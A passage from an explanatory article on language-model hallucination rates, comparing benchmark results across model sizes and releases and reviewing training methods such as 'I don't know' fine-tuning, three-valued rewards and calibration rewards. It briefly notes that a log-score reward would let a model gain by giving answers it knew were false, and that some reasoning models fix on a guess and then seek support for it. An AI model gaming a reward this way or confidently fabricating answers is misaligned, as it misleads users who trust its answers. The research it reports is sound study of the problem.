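The full-size GPT-5 does guess much more than GPT-5 mini, though. On the FACTS memory questions, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 70%, compared with 20% for GPT-5 mini. OpenAI may have trained the two differently, which could explain the gap, but there is another possible reason.

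### Are the remaining questions harder?

A model that knows more misses a different set of questions than one that knows less. In a comment on oshrimpton's post, in-silico suggested that these may be the questions where its ignorance is hardest to notice.

Suppose a small model fails to answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. In 60 of these, the name is unfamiliar, so the gap in its knowledge is easy to detect, and the model guesses on only 10%. In the other 30, the subject is familiar but the detail is missing, and it guesses on 90%. It gives 6 + 27 = 33 wrong answers, for a hallucination rate of 33/90, or 37%.

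A larger model behaves the same way on each kind of question but has learned the answers to 50 of the 60 easy-to-notice ones. Of the 40 questions it still misses, it gives wrong answers to 28 (1 + 27). Its hallucination rate is therefore 70%, almost double the smaller model's, even though it gives fewer wrong answers and is no more likely to guess on either kind of question.

Some of Li's results make this plausible. Models recalled the names of little-known bridges, universities and similar subjects 30% of the time, and their founding or opening years 26% of the time. For prominent subjects, they recalled names 73% of the time and years 47% of the time. Most texts about a famous bridge mention its name, but few mention the year it opened. A larger model may therefore recognize many subjects without knowing their details. A familiar name can also make a model less likely to decline to answer,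 as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy and named one.

Comparing the models only on questions that neither gets right would test this explanation. In the example, these are the larger model's 40 misses, and both models guess on 70% of them, so the difference disappears. If a difference remained in a real comparison, the choice of questions could not be the cause.

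Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP* page lists question-by-question results for 170 models on Li's 1,400 questions, but they can't be used for this test because wrong and declined answers both appear as 0. Li has released the models' raw responses, so someone could regrade them and run the comparison.

The AA-Omniscience totals show that harder questions can't explain the whole gap in hallucination rate between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Of every 100 questions, V4 Pro got about 43 right and GLM-5.2 about 25, so both must have missed at least 32 of the same questions. V4 Pro declined or gave partly right answers to only about 3, and GLM-5.2 gave wrong answers to only 21. On the questions both missed, V4 Pro's hallucination rate was therefore at least 89%, and GLM-5.2's was at most 67%.

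Those limits assume that the two models never get the same question right, which is very unlikely. If V4 Pro instead gets every question right that GLM-5.2 does, they have 57 misses in common, and the hallucination rates on those are 94% for V4 Pro and at most 37% for GLM-5.2. If GPT-5.5 also gets all of those questions right, harder questions explain at most 21 of the 58 percentage points between its hallucination rate and GLM-5.2's.

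A gap that remains after this test could still come from a difference in knowledge. Both models may give the wrong year for a bridge's opening, but only the larger one may have read enough about the bridge to produce a plausible date. An evaluator could check for this by asking both models to identify each subject first, then comparing their guesses only on subjects that both recognize.

### KGHaluBench

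The most striking contrast between small and large models comes from *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), but the small models were open and the larger ones proprietary (closed), so size may not explain the whole difference. A program picked random subjects from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a short overview of each, including three specific facts. If an overview did not resemble the subject's Wikipedia description, the grader counted it as being about the wrong thing. This happened in 54.75% of the overviews from open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and in 11.91% of those from the larger proprietary models.

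These groups differ in both size and openness, so the 43-point gap can't be attributed to either one alone. The seven open models in the test with at least 235 billion parameters averaged about 22%, so roughly three quarters of the gap appears between small and large open models. Size may also explain the remaining 10 points, but the closed models' sizes are unknown. One open model, Llama 3.1 405B, had a rate of 10.9%, lower than the average for the larger closed models.

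These rates leave out declined questions, so they are a poor measure of how willing a model is to guess. Robertson and colleagues also report how often each model declined, which makes it possible to calculate a hallucination rate for recognizing the subject. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Parameters | Right subject | Wrong subject | Declined | Wrong as a share of all failures |
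|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 39 | 30 | 31 | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 39 | 59 | 3 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 68 | 25 | 6 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 44 | 53 | 3 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 55 | 7 | 38 | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 76 | 24 | 1 | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | Undisclosed | 46 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | 89 | 11 | 0 | 97% |

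Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are almost the same size and recognized the same share of subjects, but Gemma made up twice as many overviews because it rarely declined. The largest open model, Kimi K2, guessed almost every time it failed, while Llama 3.1 405B usually declined. Models of similar size can also differ widely in knowledge, as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B do. The grader agreed with people's judgments about the subject only about 79% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

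The larger closed models still got many details wrong. When a model had identified the subject, the grader checked the three facts. About 27% of these were wrong for the larger closed models, compared with about 52% for the small open ones. About 40% of the responses from the more capable models contained exactly one wrong fact. Readers may find such an error harder to catch than an overview of the wrong person, because the rest of the response is correct.

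### Larger and smaller models from one family

Comparing models from the same family controls for most differences between developers. Naser's citation audit includes two pairs of models from the same family, and the larger model fabricated less in both.

Llama 4 Maverick's fabrication rate was 16 points lower than the smaller Scout's, and GPT-5-mini's was 12 points lower than GPT-5-nano's. At the looser cutoff, the gaps shrank to 6 and 8.5 points. Much of Maverick's advantage therefore seems to come from getting the details of real papers right.

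The audit doesn't count declined requests, so the larger models may have done better because they recalled more papers, not because they declined more often. Naser cautions that two pairs are too few to fit a curve relating size to fabrication.

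## Which training choices change how often a model guesses?

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 each have a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and each answers about a third of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. But K2.6, released in April 2026, had a hallucination rate of 39%, down from 65% for K2.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026). Neither size nor knowledge can explain a drop that large. Developers change many things between releases, so researchers have to train models themselves and vary one thing at a time to find out which changes matter.

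### Successive models in one line

The table compares six pairs of related models on version 1 of the test. The number of wrong answers is calculated from the accuracy and the hallucination rate, and K2.5's accuracy is calculated from its January net score of −11.

| Change | Total parameters | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 → K2.6 | 1 trillion, unchanged | 33% → 33% | 65% → 39% | 44 → 26 |
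| Kimi K2.6 → K3 | 1 → 2.8 trillion | 33% → 46% | 39% → 51% | 26 → 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro Preview | Undisclosed | 54% → 53% | 88% → 50% | 40 → 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Flash 0731 | 284 billion, unchanged | 37% → 37% | 96% → 84% | 60 → 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed | Up 4 points | 92% → 51% | Roughly halved |
| GPT-6 Sol → GPT-6.1 Sol | Undisclosed | Up 8 points | 60% → 54% | Down 7 or 8 |

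Two builds of DeepSeek's V4 Flash give the cleanest comparison, because they have the same architecture and size. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the earlier build almost always guessed when it lacked the answer. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the July build, V4 Flash 0731, as a fine-tune, which means that DeepSeek trained an existing model further on a comparatively small amount of data. That training made the model much better at agentic work and somewhat less likely to guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its Intelligence Index score rose by 10 points, while its accuracy on AA-Omniscience did not change.

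Google's change was much larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate 38 points below its predecessor's, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) attributes its higher net score to this drop. The model wrote only about 2% more text over the whole Intelligence Index, so longer reasoning is an unlikely cause. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Google used reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving, none of which obviously teaches a model to admit ignorance. Google did not publish the model's size or detailed training methods.

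A change in a model's knowledge alone can also raise or lower its hallucination rate. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 60% to 54%. Suppose GPT-6 Sol got 50 of 100 questions right and GPT-6.1 Sol got 58. GPT-6 Sol would then have answered 30 wrongly and declined 20, while GPT-6.1 Sol would have answered about 23 wrongly and declined 19. The new model would decline no more often, so its lower rate would come from correctly answering questions that the old one got wrong.

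Kimi K3's hallucination rate is 12 points higher than K2.6's, but most of that rise may come from K3 knowing more answers rather than guessing more often. K2.6 gave 26 wrong answers per 100 questions and declined about 41. If K3 had learned the answers to 13 of those 41 and otherwise behaved exactly like K2.6, it would have given wrong answers to 26 of the 54 questions it didn't answer correctly, a hallucination rate of 48%. That accounts for 9 of the 12 points. K3 is also almost three times as large as K2.6, so its higher rate is poor evidence that Moonshot trained it to guess.

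Neither effect can explain the drop in guessing from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) measured both models at maximum effort. If Sol got 55 questions right, it declined fewer than 4, and Astra declined about 20. But Astra costs two and a half times as much per unit of text, so it may well be a different, larger model rather than a retrained Sol.

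OpenAI's cheaper Terra line is harder to assess. GPT-5.6 Terra had a hallucination rate of 85% at maximum effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes its successor as "a significant step up on factuality". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the new Terra, came out on October 26. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its index to version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, so newer Terra rates are not directly comparable with the old 85%.

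When the guessing rate changes but size and accuracy stay level, post-training is the most likely cause, because more pretraining would normally add facts. But models of equal size may still come from separate pretraining runs, and a developer can change the hidden instructions that its service adds to each prompt. The AA-Omniscience prompt also includes an instruction to admit ignorance, so a model that has only become better at following instructions will guess less often on the test, even if it guesses as often as before in ordinary chat.

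Developers often change several things at once. DeepSeek (2026) credits the gains of V4.1 Flash, released in September, to new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning. The model also has a new architecture and 552 billion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Flash. Comparing the two models' hallucination rates therefore could not isolate the effect of post-training.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

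In post-training, developers use example answers to teach a model how to respond. An old worry is that if these answers contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining, they train it to guess.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-M a large set of questions, repeating each one many times with different prompts, and sorted the questions by how often the model got them right. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts.

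The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it did so. Across the runs, accuracy in percent was roughly

36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and u is the same for unknown facts. A model that had learned a set of only known facts would score about 44%, and one that had learned a set of only unknown facts about 29%. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, because the model had not yet absorbed the unknown facts.

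The result is now mainly of historical interest, and people often draw broader conclusions from it than it supports. The models answered every question, so the experiment measured damage to recall but could not measure willingness to decline. A smaller follow-up in the same paper is more relevant. The researchers replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" and trained the model again. It then answered about 59% of the test questions and got about 62% of those right, compared with 43% when it answered everything. For every 100 questions, it gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones.

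Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a question is unfamiliar, a model falls back on the kind of response its fine-tuning examples paired with unfamiliar questions. It gives a confident answer if those examples contained confident answers, and declines if they contained "I don't know".

Meta built this idea into a well-known open-weight family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states the principle that post-training should teach a model to know what it knows, without adding new knowledge. The procedure was as follows:

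1. Take a passage from the pretraining text and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
2. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times without the passage.
3. Have Llama 3 grade those answers against the passage.
4. Where the answers are consistently informative but wrong, write a refusal and train the model on that instead.

This training step probably explains part of Llama 3.1 405B's surprisingly low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Meta did not publish a version trained without it, so nobody can say how much it contributed.

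### Rewards that put declining above a wrong answer

Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own, so the ratings decide whether declining survives.

The threshold rule for test scores also applies to training rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the model should always guess. *TruthRL* (2025) instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The net score uses the same values, so the threshold is again 50%. If the model has a 40% chance of correctly saying when a bridge opened, answering earns −0.2 on average, so it should decline. At 60%, answering earns +0.2 on average, so it should answer. Changing the reward for a wrong answer to −3 would raise the threshold to 75%.

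TruthRL uses a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. For example, a model might make eight attempts at a question and give two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know".

| Response | Attempts | Two-valued reward | Relative to average | Three-valued reward | Relative to average |
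|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.375 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.625 |
| Declined | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.375 |

Training with the two-valued reward discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, while training with the three-valued reward encourages it, though less than a right answer. If six attempts had been right and only one wrong, the average three-valued reward would have been 0.625, and declining would have scored below it. Declining scores above average whenever wrong attempts outnumber right ones, so the threshold for encouraging it is again 50%.

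The table also shows that if all eight attempts are wrong, they score the same, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore cannot reinforce declining in a model that never declines. Bielik-11B, for example, declined none of Brzezinka's 1,600 questions. Someone training such a model would first have to get it to decline occasionally, perhaps by offering the option in the prompt or by fine-tuning on a few examples.

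*TruthRL* tested the method on open-weight Llama and Qwen models and four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method reduced hallucinations by 28.9% and raised a truthfulness score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, like the net score, by 21.1%. If both figures are percentage points, the model lost about 8 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 29 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 28% as much harm as a right one does good.

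A fixed reward trains the model to answer above a single confidence threshold, regardless of what the user needs. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore varies the threshold during training and states it in the prompt.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A developer can also leave the choice of threshold to the user and train the model to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence s between 0 and 1, and its reward is

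y − (y − s)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards being right and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

q − q(1 − s)² − (1 − q)s².

The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence, s, equals its probability of being right, q. For example, a model that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.36 on average if it gives its confidence as 60%, but only 0.24 if it gives 95%.

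With s = q, the expected reward simplifies to q². This increases with q, so the model's best answer also gets the highest expected reward. An answer that is 60% likely to be right gets 0.36 on average, and one that is 30% likely gets 0.09. Other ways of scoring confidence may not favor the best answer. For example, if the second term were the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported at 50% confidence, would get about −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence would get 0, so the model could increase its reward by giving answers it knew to be false.

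Damani and colleagues trained the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model with an expected calibration error of 0.37. The new reward produced an error of 0.03 with about the same accuracy. On kinds of questions not used in training, ordinary training made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it but left the error well above 0.03.

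Such a model may give as many false answers as before, but with lower stated confidence. The lower confidence would not improve its AA-Omniscience score unless someone added a line of code to replace its low-confidence answers with "I don't know".

Accurate confidence does not seem to require much knowledge. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, mostly on mathematics. The trained model was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

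### Does training a model to reason make it fabricate more?

Developers usually train models to reason with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the answers. Nearly all of these problems have solutions, so this training almost never rewards a model for saying that it can't answer.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) altered mathematics problems so that they had no answer, for instance by removing a necessary quantity. Ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems reduced the rate at which models declined the altered ones, by more than 80% in some cases. When altered problems made up 10% of the training set, the models largely recovered the ability to decline them, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

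However, an impossible mathematics problem differs from a hard factual question. The mathematics problem omits a necessary quantity, which a model can notice by reading the prompt carefully. The coal coke question from AA-Omniscience is complete, but the answer may be missing from the model's memory. The experiment is relevant here mostly because Song and colleagues found that models trained on impossible problems also declined to answer factual questions more often.

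*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline, including ones with false premises or unknown answers. Models with reasoning training declined 24% less often on average than comparable models without it, even in mathematics and science.

OpenAI's own figures show why people came to associate reasoning models with fabrication. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures:

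| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 75% |

The last column assumes that OpenAI's hallucination figures are shares of all questions. OpenAI says o3 makes more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones, which fits the table. All three models use reasoning, so reasoning itself can't explain the rise from o1 to o3. Something about the later training must have made the models decline less often.

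DeepSeek-R1 is a better test of reasoning training, because DeepSeek trained it from the same base model as its chat model V3. R1 answered 30.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly and V3 answered 24.9%. But when Vectara had both models summarize articles in early 2025, it found hallucinations in 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's. Reasoning training seems to have improved recall and reduced faithfulness to a supplied document, though R1's post-training also differed from V3's in other ways.

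The order of training steps may matter as well. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several open-weight reasoning models on factual questions. Models trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning generally hallucinated less than their non-reasoning counterparts. Models trained with only one of these steps tended to do worse. The comparison covered only a few models from different developers and was not a controlled experiment.

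Recent models suggest that reasoning training doesn't have to increase guessing. Google trained Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with reinforcement learning on theorem proving, and its hallucination rate fell by 38 points. DeepSeek's July build of V4 Flash became much better at research-level physics problems and guessed less than before. The increased guessing in the controlled experiments most likely comes from a reward that never credits declining to answer, which developers can change without giving up reasoning training.

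### What does more reasoning effort do?

Reasoning effort is easier to study than reasoning training because evaluators can run the same model at several settings. Changing the effort among the highest settings hardly affects accuracy on factual questions. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 got 56% of the AA-Omniscience questions right at high effort and 57% at the next setting up. Claude Fable 5.1 got 66% and 67% at its two highest settings. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy varied by two points across its three highest settings. Its net scores from Artificial Analysis imply 12 or 13 wrong answers per 100 questions at each setting.

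Reasoning can't replace a fact that the model never stored. It can still help when the model has stored related facts that narrow down the answer, or when the model recalls several possible answers and has to choose one.

Raising the effort setting can make a model guess more or less often. On Artificial Analysis' board before version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up, a negligible difference. Gemini 4 Carbon changed much more. Its hallucination rate on version 1.1 was 11% at high effort in October 2026 and 4% at medium effort in December.

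Carbon almost certainly gave more wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, although a better-informed model can have a higher rate without doing so, as the Kimi K3 example shows. At high effort, Carbon's accuracy was at most about 68%, so it failed to answer at least 32 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to at least 3 or 4 of them. At medium effort, it gave only about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions if it got even half of them right. These numbers are small, though, and Google may have updated the model between the two dates.

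*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) also found mixed results among older models, with more reasoning not consistently improving accuracy on SimpleQA. Where wrong answers fell, it was mostly because the models declined to answer after thinking for longer, not because they recalled more. Other models, given more reasoning, attempted questions they would otherwise have declined and got many of them wrong. In some cases a model settled on an early guess and then looked for reasons to support it.

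A setting called "high" therefore does not guarantee careful answers. Anyone who wants fewer fabrications from a particular model should test it at two or three settings, which takes little compute compared with anything that involves retraining.

### What does caution cost?

A model that declines more often will usually decline some questions it would have answered correctly. If it chose which questions to decline at random, its correct answers would fall in the same proportion as its total answers. Accuracy was level in three of the pairs at the start, so we can compare their results with those expected from declining at random.

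| Change | Answers given per 100 | Right answers | Right answers if withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 → K2.6 | 77 → 59 | 33 → 33 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro Preview | 94 → 77 | 54 → 53 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Flash 0731 | 97 → 90 | 37 → 37 | 34 |

Gemini withheld about 17 answers per 100 questions and lost only one correct answer, while Kimi lost none. The new models must have separated wrong answers from right ones fairly well, which fits the familiarity signals that researchers found inside open-weight models. Some losses could be hidden, because accuracy would stay the same if a model learned new facts but declined as many questions it could have answered correctly. The DeepSeek result is weaker because three points is not much more than the rounding error on a few totals.

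Users may still find the remaining loss of correct answers irritating. *TruthRL*'s apparent loss of 8 points and Gekhman and colleagues' loss of 7 are both large enough to notice, and the lost answers are likely to include some the model would have given with moderate confidence. A developer whose customers compare products on accuracy has a reason to avoid such losses, as Kalai and colleagues argue.

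It is less certain whether caution carries over to new kinds of questions. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) trained open-weight models to decline questions they had got wrong, and found that this carried over to datasets outside the training set. Song and colleagues found that caution learned on mathematics carried over to factual questions. Damani and colleagues improved calibration on unfamiliar datasets, but it was still much worse there than on HotpotQA.

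These tests mostly use short questions with a single answer, and transfer seems worse when the form or subject of the request changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined short questions far more often than requests for references, and Gemma-4-12B often declined questions about people but rarely those about cities. A model trained to decline biographical questions may learn something closer to "be careful about people" than "be careful when unsure".

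Anyone with enough hardware can apply these methods to an open-weight model, whereas customers of a closed model depend largely on its developer. But people can also make an open model worse. A company that fine-tunes one on its own product manuals is training it on facts that were missing from its earlier training data, much as Gekhman and colleagues did. The company could reduce the risk by stopping the training early and by adding questions about nonexistent products, with "I don't know" as the answer. It should also count wrong and declined answers before and after fine-tuning, using questions unlike the ones in the training data.
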